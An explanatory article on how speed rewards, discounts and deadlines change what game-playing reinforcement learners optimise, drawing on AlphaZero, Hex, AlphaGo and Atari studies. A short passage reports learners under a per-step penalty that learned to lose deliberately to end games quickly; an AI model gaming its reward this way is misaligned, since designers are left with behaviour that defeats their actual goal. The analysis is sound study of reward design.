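# Rewarding faster wins: how time-dependent rewards change what a game-playing learner optimises

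## Rewards, game length, and why a player rewarded only for winning wastes moves

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour so that its total reward tends to rise. Researchers have long tested such programs on board games because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and the winner is clear.

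The usual and simplest reward for a board game is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given once, when the game ends. This win-only reward does not depend on how long the game lasted. A designer who wants quicker wins can subtract a small amount for every move, make later results count for less, or add a bonus for a short game. Each of these is a speed reward, meaning a change that makes the same result worth more or less depending on when it comes. Speed rewards are often harmless, but they change which way of playing is best, and a badly chosen one can lead a learner to give up winning chances to finish early.

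### A race between two kings

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, used a small game they call the opposition game, after a theme in chess endings. The board is three squares wide and nine long. Each side has a single king, which starts on its own back rank and moves one square in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far rank. If nobody has won after 180 plies (a ply is one move by one player), the game is a draw.

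In one position from their paper, Black is to move and can win in 11 plies with one move or in 15 with another. Every other move loses.

A policy is a rule for choosing a move in each position. The rule can involve chance, such as playing the fast move 70% of the time. The return is the total reward of one game, and the learner tries to find a policy with the highest possible average return. The value of a position under a given policy is the average return expected from that position. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, so a value of +1 for Black is −1 for White.

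Suppose Black plays the fast move with probability q and the slow one otherwise, and makes no mistakes afterwards. Both moves lead to a win, so the value of the position is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1, which is 1 for any q. Always playing the fast move, always playing the slow one, and choosing between them by coin toss are therefore all optimal policies.

A discount factor below 1 would break the tie. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each move made before the reward arrives. With γ = 0.99, the fast win is worth about 0.895 and the slow one about 0.860, so only the fast move is best.

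### How AlphaZero chooses between two winning moves

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known learner to use the win-only reward. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it no knowledge of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go beyond the rules. It learned by self-play, playing both sides of each game and learning from the results.

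A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a number v, which estimates the average final result from that position. A tree search then explores possible continuations. Each simulation follows moves that have few visits so far, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with high v. In training, the search ran 800 simulations before every move, then picked each move with probability proportional to its number of visits.

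After each game, training pulls v towards the actual result z (−1, 0 or +1) and the network's move probabilities p towards the proportions π in which the search visited the moves. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The formula includes neither the length of the game nor a discount.

When two moves both lead to a certain win, v should be equal for both, so the choice between them depends on the network's prior probabilities, the visit counts and small errors in v. The search tends to visit moves that the network already rates as probable, and training then makes the network rate the visited moves as more probable. The learner can therefore keep winning in a roundabout way because that way came up early and was never penalised.

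A player rewarded only for the result also treats all draws as equal. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero forced an immediate draw with a pawn move. AlphaZero had assigned a value of 0 to all the drawing moves, but a grandmaster who looked at its calculations called this one the worst of them in practice, since the alternatives carried no risk and left the opponent chances to go wrong.

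A player rewarded only for winning still has a slight reason to finish quickly if it sometimes errs, because each extra move is another chance to blunder. Suppose Black misplays its king once in a thousand moves, and any error loses the game. The fast win, which takes six Black moves, then succeeds with probability 0.994, compared with 0.992 for the slow win, which takes eight. The win-only reward reflects this, but the difference is tiny, easily smaller than the error in the network's estimate, and it shrinks further as the player improves.

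The second, more important complication is that a policy can keep a win available at every turn without ever winning. In the opposition game, the kings can step back and forth, so a policy playing Black can always choose a move that leaves it able to force a win, yet never finish the game. None of these moves is a mistake when judged individually, but the policy's return is 0 because the game reaches the 180-ply limit.

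Schmidt and colleagues saw something close to this when they played their learners against a perfect opponent in 18-game matches, with two games from each of the nine starting positions. They scored each game on a scale that fell steadily with its length. Learners trained on the win-only reward took a long time to unlearn moves that let games run out of time. Even at the end of training, they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions, since that reward gives −1 for a loss whether it takes 10 plies or 30. Learners trained on a reward that declined with game length reached perfect play quickly, though some of their lead came from training on the same scale that the test used. The timeouts are harder to attribute to the scoring, because a won game that ends as a draw is a failure under the win-only reward too.

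### The Hex study

The most direct evidence comes from Hex, a game without draws in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells until one of them has a chain of pieces from one edge of the board to the opposite edge. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero-style players on a 9×9 board, which the researcher Andy Jones had trained and published in 2021. When it moved first, as Black, the main player won about 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program.

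In one test position from Lovering and colleagues, Black can win at once by completing its chain. Black can also play a neighbouring cell that forms a "bridge", a pair of links of which the opponent can block only one, and win a turn later. The researchers ran the player's search on this position 100 times, and in most runs it put more probability on the bridge than on the immediate win. MoHex would have won at once, because its programmers hard-coded it to take the shortest connection.

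In another position, taken from a self-play game, Black already has three bridges that together guarantee the chain. Six moves bring the end of the game closer, but the player sometimes chose a seventh that does nothing useful. Out of 100 continuations from this position, 49 took more moves than necessary. The player's value estimates were above 0.99 for every available move, so they gave the search almost no basis for choosing between them.

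Lovering and colleagues give the explanation that the formula suggests: training contains no term or discount that encourages a quicker win, so the estimates reflect only whether a move eventually wins. Their test results count against the rival explanation that the player did not see the winning connection. In positions where it had to use a connection or lose, the fully trained player used it. When they loosened the positions so that a slip no longer lost the game, it played the expected move less often. This would be expected from a player that knows the move but has no reason to hurry.

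It is unclear how many of the wasted moves come from the player's indifference to game length. The player also filled "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever occupies them, in about a quarter of the tests built around such cells. The network represented dead cells less well than other patterns, and Lovering and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the reward is the cause. They also did not retrain the player with a discount to see whether it stopped wasting moves. The comparison of rewards in the opposition game partly tests this, but in a much smaller game.

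The problem is mild in Hex because every ply permanently fills a cell. A game on a 9×9 board cannot last beyond 81 plies, and a player with an unbreakable connection can waste moves without risk. Chess has no such safeguard, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is well known among computer-chess enthusiasts for its aimless endgames.

### AlphaGo's "slack" moves

Go players had noticed something similar years earlier. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, and commentators repeatedly remarked on moves that seemed to give something up for no gain. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, described move 80 of the first game as "slack". In *Four More Games*, a blog post from the day of that game, Kierulf (2016) wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was clearing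 up the area to reduce its risk. Commentators also called move 167 of the second game slack, and Lovering and colleagues suggest it may have had the same cause as the wasted moves in Hex.

These stories are imperfect evidence. The commentators expected AlphaGo to win by more points, not to win faster, and a bigger margin in Go does not make the game noticeably shorter. The parallel with Hex is that the reward counted neither points nor speed. Kierulf's guess also describes something other than indifference. The two can look alike to an observer, but a player that gives up points to make its win safer is choosing the better move by the win-only standard, whereas the Hex player was choosing among moves that it rated as nearly equal.

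At move 58 of the fifth game, AlphaGo made another famously odd choice, an exchange that let a whole group of its stones die. Fan, Gu and Zhou report in *Challenge Match*, the commentary DeepMind published, that AlphaGo's estimated winning chance barely moved. But that estimate had been only 56% at move 26, and the game was still open, so AlphaGo was not wasting moves in a won position.

*SAI* (2019), which presents a Go program that aims for high scores, reports a review of 40 anonymised games by two strong amateurs. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of the 20 games won by Leela Zero, an open-source remake of AlphaGo Zero, and in 18 of the 20 won by the score-seeking program. The sample is small and the programs differed in more than their aims, but the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

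### Does the designer want speed at all?

Slow wins do not necessarily need fixing. In chess, as in most board games, a win on move 140 scores the same as a win on move 40, so a learner that takes its time is still playing the game as the rules define it. A speed reward changes the game slightly, and a risky quick win may then be worth more than a safe slow one. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) raises the same concern about margins of victory. If points were the reward, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point, and play would get weaker. A designer who wants faster wins therefore has to justify the change.

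The argument for rewarding faster wins is easy to make when training cuts off long games, as many set-ups do. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws, and the opposition game has a 180-ply limit. Under such a limit, a win that would come too late doesn't count. The win-only reward partly reflects this, since the learner receives 0 instead of +1 when the game is cut off, but a win one ply before the limit earns the same reward as a win in ten plies. The learner also needs a measure of how close the limit is, such as the count of moves played that AlphaZero's network received. A network given only the positions of the pieces cannot distinguish a comfortable win from one that the limit is about to cut off.

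Saving computation is another common reason to want shorter games. AlphaZero's chess training ran to 44 million games at 800 simulations per move, so one extra ply in the average game would have meant some 35 billion extra simulations. A hundred plies of shuffling in won positions would be a serious waste. But the designer can use a simpler remedy and stop games that are already decided, without changing the reward. In its test matches AlphaZero resigned when its estimated winning rate fell to 5%, and its opponents had their own resignation rules. Stopping early relies on the estimate being right, however, and if the designer does it throughout training, the learner gets little practice in finishing games.

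A designer may also care about wins per hour, for instance when a program plays game after game against a queue of opponents. Speed is then part of the goal. Suppose one policy wins 95% of its games and averages 60 plies per game, while another wins 90% and averages 50. Over a thousand plies, the slower policy gets about 15.8 wins and the faster one gets 18. The slower policy is better for a single game, but a designer who wants the most wins per hour should prefer the faster one.

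Wasted moves also bother people who play against the program or study its games. Few human opponents enjoy playing on for a hundred moves in a lost position, and people studying the games cannot tell whether a slack move has a purpose. The Go program KataGo gives some weight to the size of a win as well as to winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, justifies this by its usefulness in analysing human games and in handicap play. In games that have no score, the same reasons support rewarding faster wins.

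Finally, Schmidt and colleagues note that a player who wastes moves occasionally loses its advantage and gets a worse result. A designer worried about this values speed only as a means to winning, and so should reward a saved move only to the extent that it makes the win safer.

### The wish, the reward and the play

These reasons call for different rewards. When a trained player disappoints, it is easier to tell what went wrong if we separate the result the designer wants, the reward the designer writes down, and what the trained player does. DeepMind's safety researchers drew a similar distinction in 2018. Analytics India Magazine reported that their "ideal specification" is the designer's wishes, and their "design specification" is the version used to build the system, such as a reward function. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, picks out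 their third term, the "revealed" specification, which is the goal one would infer from the system's behaviour.

The players in this section's two small games wasted moves for different reasons. The Hex player did what it was rewarded for, which was to win, no matter how late. Anyone irritated by its endgames wants something the reward did not include. The learners that ran out of time in the opposition game fell short of the reward itself, which was +1 for a win and 0 for the draws they got. With more training they unlearned most of the moves that wasted time. More training would do little for the Hex player, whose estimates were already close to 1 for every move on the board.

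## Choosing the form: a cost per move, a discount, or a bonus for a quick win

A penalty for every move, a discount on later rewards and a bonus for a quick win all make a fast win worth more than a slow one. Their effects differ when the player is drawing or losing, or when it cannot predict how long the game will last.

### The three formulas

Let T be the length of a game in plies and z its result (+1, 0 or −1). A step cost subtracts c for each ply, and a discount multiplies the result by γ for each ply. A quick-win bonus adds at most b to the reward for a win and doesn't change the reward for a draw or a loss. The bonus shrinks steadily with the length of the game and reaches zero at ply N, which would naturally be the move limit if the game has one.

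The learner maximises the average return, so the table also gives that average for a policy that wins with probability w and loses with probability l.

| Form | Return of one game | Average return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost | z − cT | w − l − c × (average length of all games) |
| Discount | γ^T z | w × (average of γ^T over wins) − l × (average of γ^T over losses) |
| Quick-win bonus | 1 + b(1 − T/N) for a win, z otherwise | w × (1 + b − b × (average length of wins)/N) − l |

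The step cost applies to every game whatever its result, so the lengths of lost and drawn games count as much as those of won games. The bonus falls by b/N with each ply of a won game, so it is equivalent to a larger reward for winning plus a step cost that applies only to won games. The discount is harder to work with because the average of γ^T depends on how game lengths are distributed, not just on their mean.

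If all games last equally long, neither a step cost nor a discount changes the best policy. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) proves this for the discount. If every game lasts exactly H steps and a success earns a reward of 1 at the end, the average return is γ^H times the chance of success, so the same policies maximise both. A quick-win bonus can still change the best policy, because it raises the reward for a win but not for a draw or a loss, which makes some risky attempts to win worthwhile.

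### What a losing player should do

The next table gives the returns for games of 20 and 60 plies, with c = 0.005, γ = 0.98, b = 0.5 and N = 100. With these values, each extra ply lowers the return from a win by 0.005 under both the bonus and the step cost.

| Form | Win in 20 or 60 | Draw in 20 or 60 | Loss in 20 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | 0.90 or 0.70: hurry | −0.10 or −0.30: hurry | −1.10 or −1.30: hurry |
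| Discount | 0.668 or 0.298: hurry | 0 or 0: indifferent | −0.668 or −0.298: delay |
| Quick-win bonus | 1.40 or 1.20: hurry | 0 or 0: indifferent | −1 or −1: indifferent |

Under a step cost, a player that is sure to lose does best to lose at once. That suits a designer who wants to save computation, since AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per ply whether the game is lost or won, but it suits a human sparring partner much less. It is also dangerous, because a program that misjudges a position as lost will give up a game it could have saved. Drawn positions have the same problem. A grandmaster thought the immediate draw AlphaZero forced was the worst of the drawing moves, but a step cost would make it the best of them.

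A discount has the opposite effect on a losing player. A loss of −1 shrinks towards 0 the later it comes, so the player holds out as long as it can, and an opponent trained on the same reward will do the same when it is losing. Holding out gives the winning side more chances to make a mistake, which is how good human players defend bad positions. But because a discount lengthens the games a player is losing as well as shortening those it is winning, the average game may not get shorter.

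The discount and the bonus keep a win above a draw and a draw above a loss however long the game, but a step cost can put a long win below a short draw. With a cost of c = 0.005 per ply, a win after 250 plies returns −0.25, less than a draw after 20. The longer the games the rules allow, the smaller c must be to prevent this.

Without a speed reward, the best policies are the same whether a loss, a draw and a win score −1, 0 and 1 or 0, ½ and 1, but with a discount the choice of scale matters. On the second scale, a loss is worth 0 at any time, so a losing player no longer cares about delay, and a draw is worth ½γ^T, so a player heading for a draw now hurries. Under a step cost, adding a constant to every result changes nothing.

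Some rewards mix these properties. One that Schmidt and colleagues tried in the opposition game is z(1 − T/N), under which a win falls linearly from +1 at zero moves to 0 at the time limit, and a loss rises from −1 to 0. It treats wins, draws and losses as a discount does, but each ply shrinks a win or loss by the same amount. Pascal Pons's exact solver for Connect Four, which *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses as its reference for perfect play, scores moves on a similar scale. An immediate win scores (43 − n)/2, where n is the number of discs already on the board, and a draw scores 0. The loser's score is the winner's with the sign reversed, so a slower loss scores better than a quick one.

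The quick-win bonus is also used outside board games. *CrossEnv* (2026), a system for training AI agents on long computer tasks, adds up to 0.05 to the reward for efficiency, but only if the agent passes every check and gives a valid final answer, so the agent gains nothing from failing fast. In one class of tasks, the agent gets the full bonus for finishing within 18 turns, and the bonus then falls linearly to zero at 32. Because the bonus doesn't grow below 18 turns, it gives the agent no reason to cut corners on a task that is already going quickly.

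### When the length of the game is uncertain

Suppose a player must choose between a line that wins in exactly 40 plies and one that wins in either 20 or 60, with equal probability. Both average 40 plies. With the step cost above, both return 0.80 on average. With a discount of 0.98, the fixed-length line is worth 0.98^40 = 0.446, while the variable one is worth (0.668 + 0.298)/2 = 0.483. The player should therefore choose the variable line, unless the fixed-length line could win in about 36 plies or fewer.

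This happens because a discount removes a fixed percentage per ply, so later plies take less off. Winning 20 plies sooner gains 0.222, while winning 20 plies later loses 0.148. The graph of γ^T against T falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Such a curve is convex, which means the average of any two points on it lies above the curve at their midpoint. For losses, the minus sign turns the curve upside down and reverses the preference. A sure loss in 40 plies returns −0.446, while an even chance of losing in 20 or 60 returns −0.483 on average, so a losing player should prefer the predictable line.

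Economists have studied the same effect in people. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) considers a fixed prize that arrives at a random time, such as the payment for an item offered at a set price before a buyer has been found. Anyone who discounts with a convex curve prefers the random date to a certain date equal to its average, which the paper calls an absurdity of the standard model. Hyperbolic discounting, a popular alternative in which the discount rate falls as the wait gets longer, leads to the same preference, since *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) lists it among the convex models.

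People are less consistent. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which subjects made five choices of this kind. Only 2.9% always chose the random date, and 12.4% never did. A designer who picks γ to express a mild wish for quick games also makes the learner favour gambling on game length, a preference the designer probably doesn't share. With γ = 0.999, the gap between the two winning lines shrinks to about 0.0002, so the effect matters mainly for strong discounts.

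The quick-win bonus falls linearly up to ply N, so within that range only the average length of a win matters, not how much it varies. If the bonus is capped, the agent should play for a predictable finish near the cap. In the *CrossEnv* example, finishing in exactly 18 turns earns the full 0.05, while an even chance of finishing in 8 or 28 turns earns about 0.032 on average.

A discount γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each move, as Littman described it in 1994 in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. With a discount of 0.98, there is a 2% chance at every ply that the game ends and scores zero. A sure win in 40 plies is then reached with probability 0.446, which is also its discounted value. This also explains why the losing player stalls, since a longer game is more likely to be interrupted. Littman trained players with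 γ = 0.9 on a soccer game played on a small grid, and in one set of test matches every step had a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the equivalence back to at least 1970.

### Deadlines and the clock

If a designer cares only whether the player wins within N moves, the reward can be 1 for such a win and 0 for anything else. The player is then indifferent between a win in 5 moves and one just inside the limit, and whether it prefers a sure win to a gamble depends on where the limit falls. For example, if one line always wins at ply 40 and another is equally likely to win at ply 20 or ply 60, a limit at ply 50 makes the sure win worth 1 and the gamble worth 0.5. Moving the limit to ply 30 reduces the value of the sure win to 0 and leaves the gamble at 0.5.

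With a deadline, the best move in a position depends on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car stuck in a traffic queue. At each step the driver can stay in the queue, with a 50% chance of moving forward, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of crashing. The only reward is 1 for reaching an exit nine places ahead before time runs out.

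For a car one place from the exit, the best action depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting 50%, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, the driver should wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking straight away and trying again if the car merely fails to move succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

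A learner that sees the position but not the clock can't make this distinction. When Pardo and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm the remaining time as an extra input, it learned the right mixture of waiting and overtaking. Without that input, it settled on various inferior policies, depending on the random seed. In another of their examples, the learner can wait and receive nothing, or jump once for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but a learner without a clock can't tell when that is, so the best it can do is never jump.

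Time can matter in this way even if nobody rewards speed. In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) modelled a robot soccer match of 120 steps in which only the final result counts. A balanced style of play gives each side a 5% chance of scoring per step. An offensive style gives the team 25% and its opponents 50%, and a defensive style gives them 1% and 2%. The balanced style has the best average goal difference, but using it throughout wins only 44% of matches and loses 44%. The optimal policy is to attack when behind with little time left, and to defend a lead. It wins about 50% and loses 35%. However, the problem is larger, because the program must find the best action for each combination of state, score and time remaining.

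Whether a player needs to know how many moves have been played, under the ordinary speed rewards, depends on the form of the reward. With a constant step cost, the total penalty for past moves is the same whatever the player does next. With a constant discount, past moves multiply the value of every option by the same factor. In both cases the best move depends only on the position, provided the rules set no time limit.

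The quick-win bonus lacks this property. Suppose a player can accept a certain draw or try a move that immediately wins or loses the game. With b = 0.5 and N = 100, a win at ply 20 is worth 1.4, so the risk is worth taking if it succeeds more than about 42% of the time. By ply 100 the bonus has gone and the threshold is 50%. The straight-line scale that Schmidt and colleagues used depends on the clock even more strongly. With a limit of 180 plies, an extra ply at the start reduces the value of a win by 1/180, but when 20 plies remain it reduces the remaining value by 1/20. A designer who uses either reward should give the network the move count.

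A program can also learn about every deadline at once. In *C-Learning*, Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020) train a network to estimate the chance of reaching a goal within h steps, for any h the user supplies. The estimate for h steps comes from the best estimate for h − 1 steps at the next state. It is 1 once the learner reaches the goal and 0 if the steps run out first. A smaller h gives faster but riskier behaviour, so the user can choose between speed and safety after training.

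Naderian and colleagues also point out that deadlines can be easier to learn from than discounts. Suppose the best move reaches the goal in five steps and a wasteful one in seven. With γ = 0.99, their values are 0.951 and 0.932, and small estimation errors could hide the difference. With a deadline of five steps, the values are 1 and 0. This advantage depends on setting the right deadline, because both moves would be worth 1 if seven steps were allowed.

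*A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) applies a similar idea to Go problems on a 7×7 board, where White wins by making any group of stones permanently safe. The network estimates White's chance of winning within d moves of the current position, for each d up to 30. If White succeeds on the twelfth move, training counts a win only for deadlines of 12 moves or more. The method adjusts the deadline for a win as self-play goes on.

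If a deadline is measured from the current position, a player can put off a win indefinitely, like the kings in the opposition game. When the goal is always to win within the next 30 moves, a forced win in 10 meets it now, and a forced win in 10 will still meet it a move later. Counting the deadline from the start of the game prevents indefinite delay.

### Discounts that change with time

Designers sometimes vary the discount factor γ during a game to make the learner more or less impatient. If the learner applies each new γ to all future rewards, its plans can reverse. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a choice between 100 points at step 3 and 110 points at step 4. At the start, γ is 0.95 and the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so the learner plans to wait for the larger reward. One step later, γ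 has dropped to 0.75 and the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so the learner switches to the earlier reward. With a constant γ of 0.75, it would have preferred the earlier reward from the start.

A chess player with this reward might spend thirty moves preparing a slow, safe win and then switch to a risky attack, even though nothing unexpected has happened on the board. Gan and colleagues cite a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that only a constant discount factor avoids such reversals. They treat the learner at each step as a separate player with its own preferences, and look for a policy that none of these players would want to depart from. Finding one can be far harder than solving the same problem with a constant discount.

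Reversals arise when the reward for the same complete game depends on when the learner evaluates it. A fixed deadline doesn't cause them. A player with a fixed deadline may wait now and overtake later, but it could have planned that from the beginning, because its reward for each complete game never changes. The same is true of the quick-win bonus if N counts from the first move.

### Discounting as an aid to learning

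A discount can express a preference for winning sooner, but many programs use one because it makes learning easier. A learner often estimates the value of one position from its own estimate for the next, so errors can compound. Multiplying by γ at each step shrinks them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in a never-ending problem with bounded rewards, a discount below 1 keeps the return finite and guarantees that repeated exact updates of this kind converge to the correct values. Littman adds that some games have no optimal strategy without a discount, because it is always better to put off a risky action for one more move.

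A move limit keeps a board game's return finite even without a discount, and Pardo and colleagues note that γ = 1 is then possible. Learners still often do better with γ below 1. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), a study of Atari video games, reports convergence problems with no discount and poor scores with factors between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999. The best factor varied by game. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports one Atari learner's median score, as a percentage of a human's, at four discount factors: 144% at 0.99, 212% at 0.995, 209% at 0.998 and 115% at 0.999. The researchers wanted high game scores in every run, so the differences don't measure how much they valued speed.

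Changing the discount factor during training can help the learner. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) started with a low factor and raised it towards 0.99 in small steps. Learning was faster in four of five Atari games and about the same in the fifth.

In *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation*, Long, Blair and van Hoof (2022) wanted to maximise total reward, for which γ = 1 "would seem appropriate", but they got the best results with 0.99. The clearest case was Freeway, an Atari game in which the player scores by crossing a busy road as often as possible before time runs out. With little discounting, the learner seemed to repeat the first route across that it found, however slow. Heavier discounting pushed it towards short routes, and it finished with a higher score. Because time was limited, quick crossings were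 the way to score well even without a discount, but the discount apparently helped a learner with little experience to find them. The method is an older one, limited to 100,000 interactions per game, and the explanation is the experimenters' guess, which they did not test separately.

A step cost can help learning too. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that penalising each action can make an intractable search for a goal tractable. This is probably because places the learner has already visited without success start to look worse than places it has not tried. But a step cost is part of the reward, where readers expect to find the designer's aims, while the discount is usually listed with the training settings.

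This makes it hard to infer a designer's purpose from γ. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained a Connect Four player with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and γ = 0.75. Taken literally, a win five steps away is then worth less than a quarter of a win now, but nobody values Connect Four wins that way. The discount's stated purpose was to pass the reward back to earlier moves. A γ below 1 can also hide a design fault. Pardo and colleagues found that learners without a clock input often diverged drastically at γ = 1 and did better at 0.99, so a designer might settle on 0.99 when the real problem was the missing input.

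Whatever the reason for choosing a discount, it can still change which policy is best. In *Metaoptimization on a Distributed System for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), changing the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network, affected how quickly and stably Atari players improved but not noticeably how they ended up playing. By contrast, slightly lowering the discount factor γ in one game made them stay in the middle of the screen, where they were more exposed to attack. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a factor close enough to 1 preserves the best undiscounted policy in any finite set of problems of limited length, but the factor that makes learning stable may not be that close.

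The two uses can also conflict. Suppose a designer adds a step cost of 0.005 to a learner that already trains with γ = 0.99 for stability. The discount also applies to the step costs, so they total at most 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5, even in an endless game. A loss in 20 plies returns about −0.91 and a loss in 60 about −0.77. The step cost alone would make a losing player hurry, but the combined return favours stalling. Only a step cost above 1 − γ, here 0.01 per ply, would make the learner hurry.

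## Setting the size: how much winning chance a saved move may cost

The size of a speed reward determines how much winning chance the learner will give up to save a move. If the learner receives a fixed penalty for each move, a short calculation gives this amount.

### The exchange rate

Take a game without draws. Let p be the probability that a policy wins and d the average length of its games. The average result is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so with a step cost of c the value of the starting position is

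2p − 1 − cd.

Shortening the average game by Δd moves adds cΔd to the expected reward. Lowering the winning chance by Δp subtracts 2Δp, because a loss scores two points less than a win. Saving Δd moves therefore makes up for a drop in winning chance of up to cΔd/2. At c = 0.01, saving twenty moves makes up for a drop of up to 0.01 × 20/2 = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

That is a large loss of winning chance from a per-move penalty that looks tiny beside a reward of 1. It is safer to choose an acceptable loss first and calculate c from it. A designer who would accept one more loss in every hundred games to make the average game ten moves shorter should set c = 2 × 0.01/10 = 0.002. If c is small enough, no possible saving in moves justifies any loss of winning chance, and speed only decides between options that are equally likely to win.

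How much winning chance the learner would give up for a shorter game also depends on whether the game has draws and whether the program subtracts c for every ply or only for the learner's own moves. Turning a win into a draw lowers the reward by one point instead of two, so the learner would accept turning twenty percentage points of its wins into draws to save the same twenty moves. Subtracting c only for the learner's moves roughly halves the total penalty, and so halves the winning chance it would give up for a shorter game.

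Because d includes lost games, a policy can get the same saving by losing sooner as by winning sooner, so a step penalty can make losing on purpose worthwhile. *SkyNet* (2026) trained card-game players, and in its early experiments a penalty per step often led to policies that simply ended the game as fast as possible.

### A sure win in 100 moves or a likely one in 10

*Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) describes a game played for a dollar against a fixed opponent, with no draws. One policy always wins, in 100 moves. Another wins 60% of its games but needs only 10 moves on average. For simplicity, both lengths are treated as fixed here.

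For a single game, the 100-move policy is better because it earns $1 on average, while the 10-move policy earns 0.6 − 0.4 = $0.20. But over an evening of many games, the 10-move policy makes twice as much money, even though it loses four games in ten, because it earns $0.02 per move and the 100-move policy earns $0.01.

With a step cost, the 100-move policy is worth 1 − 100c and the 10-move policy is worth 0.2 − 10c. These are equal when 90c = 0.8, or c ≈ 0.0089. The exchange rate gives the same answer, because the 10-move policy gives up 40 percentage points of winning chance to save 90 moves.

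The learner switches abruptly from one policy to the other. If these are the only two available, it wins every game at c = 0.0088 and 60% of them at c = 0.0090. The exchange rate determines which trades the learner will accept, but how much winning chance it loses also depends on which trades the game offers. A designer who has raised c in small steps without seeing harm may therefore see the win rate drop sharply at the next step.

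A real game offers many policies between these two, but some are not best at any step cost. Suppose a third policy wins 75% of its games in 60 moves. The 100-move policy earns more reward than this one when c is below 0.0125, and the 10-move policy earns more when c is above 0.006. These ranges cover every value of c, so at least one of the two policies always earns more than the third. A designer who wants an average of 60 moves can still get it by using the 100-move policy for five games in nine and the 10-move policy for the rest, which wins 82% of the time. If the third policy instead won 90% of its games in 60 moves, it would be best for any c between 0.005 and 0.012.

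Raising c can never make the best policy's games longer on average. Suppose one policy is best at a low c and another at a higher c. If the second policy had longer games on average, raising c would reduce its total reward by more than the first's, so it could not have overtaken the first. The same reasoning shows that the best policy's average result never improves as c rises. A designer can therefore raise c to move the best policy from the most wins towards the shortest games, although the change may happen in jumps.

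### What a discount charges

With a discount factor γ, the 100-move policy is worth γ^100 and the 10-move policy is worth 0.2 × γ^10. These are equal when γ^90 = 0.2, which gives γ ≈ 0.982. The learner chooses the sure win if γ is higher than this and the quick gamble if it is lower.

Under a discount, the winning chance a player would give up to save a move depends on the reward it expects, because the discount removes a percentage of that reward. The table shows how many percentage points of winning chance a player would give up to shorten a game from 60 moves to 40, assuming fixed game lengths and no draws. The last column is for a quick-win bonus that adds 1 to the reward for an instant win and shrinks to zero by move 100.

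| Winning chance in 60 moves | Step cost of 0.01 | Discount of 0.99, losses paid −1 | Discount of 0.99, losses paid 0 | Quick-win bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 7.7 |
| 60% | 10 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 10 | would need to gain 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

With a step cost, the winning chance worth giving up to save a move is the same in every position. With a discount and a reward of −1 for a loss, it is large in a won position and falls to zero in an even one. A player with a 30% chance of winning does better by prolonging the game, so a shorter game is worth choosing only if it brings some extra winning chance.

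Neither pattern is obviously right. A designer who wants to speed up won games and leave close ones alone may like the discount, because it makes the player give up more winning chance per saved move when it is more likely to win. But these larger sacrifices come in the positions where the player has most to lose by taking a risk. A player with a certain win would give up nine percentage points of winning chance to save twenty moves.

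### Paying losses 0 instead of −1

The two discount columns differ a lot, although only the reward for a loss changes between them. In the dollar game, a reward of 0 for a loss makes the 10-move policy worth 0.6 × γ^10, so the preferred policy changes when γ^90 = 0.6, at γ ≈ 0.994 instead of 0.982.

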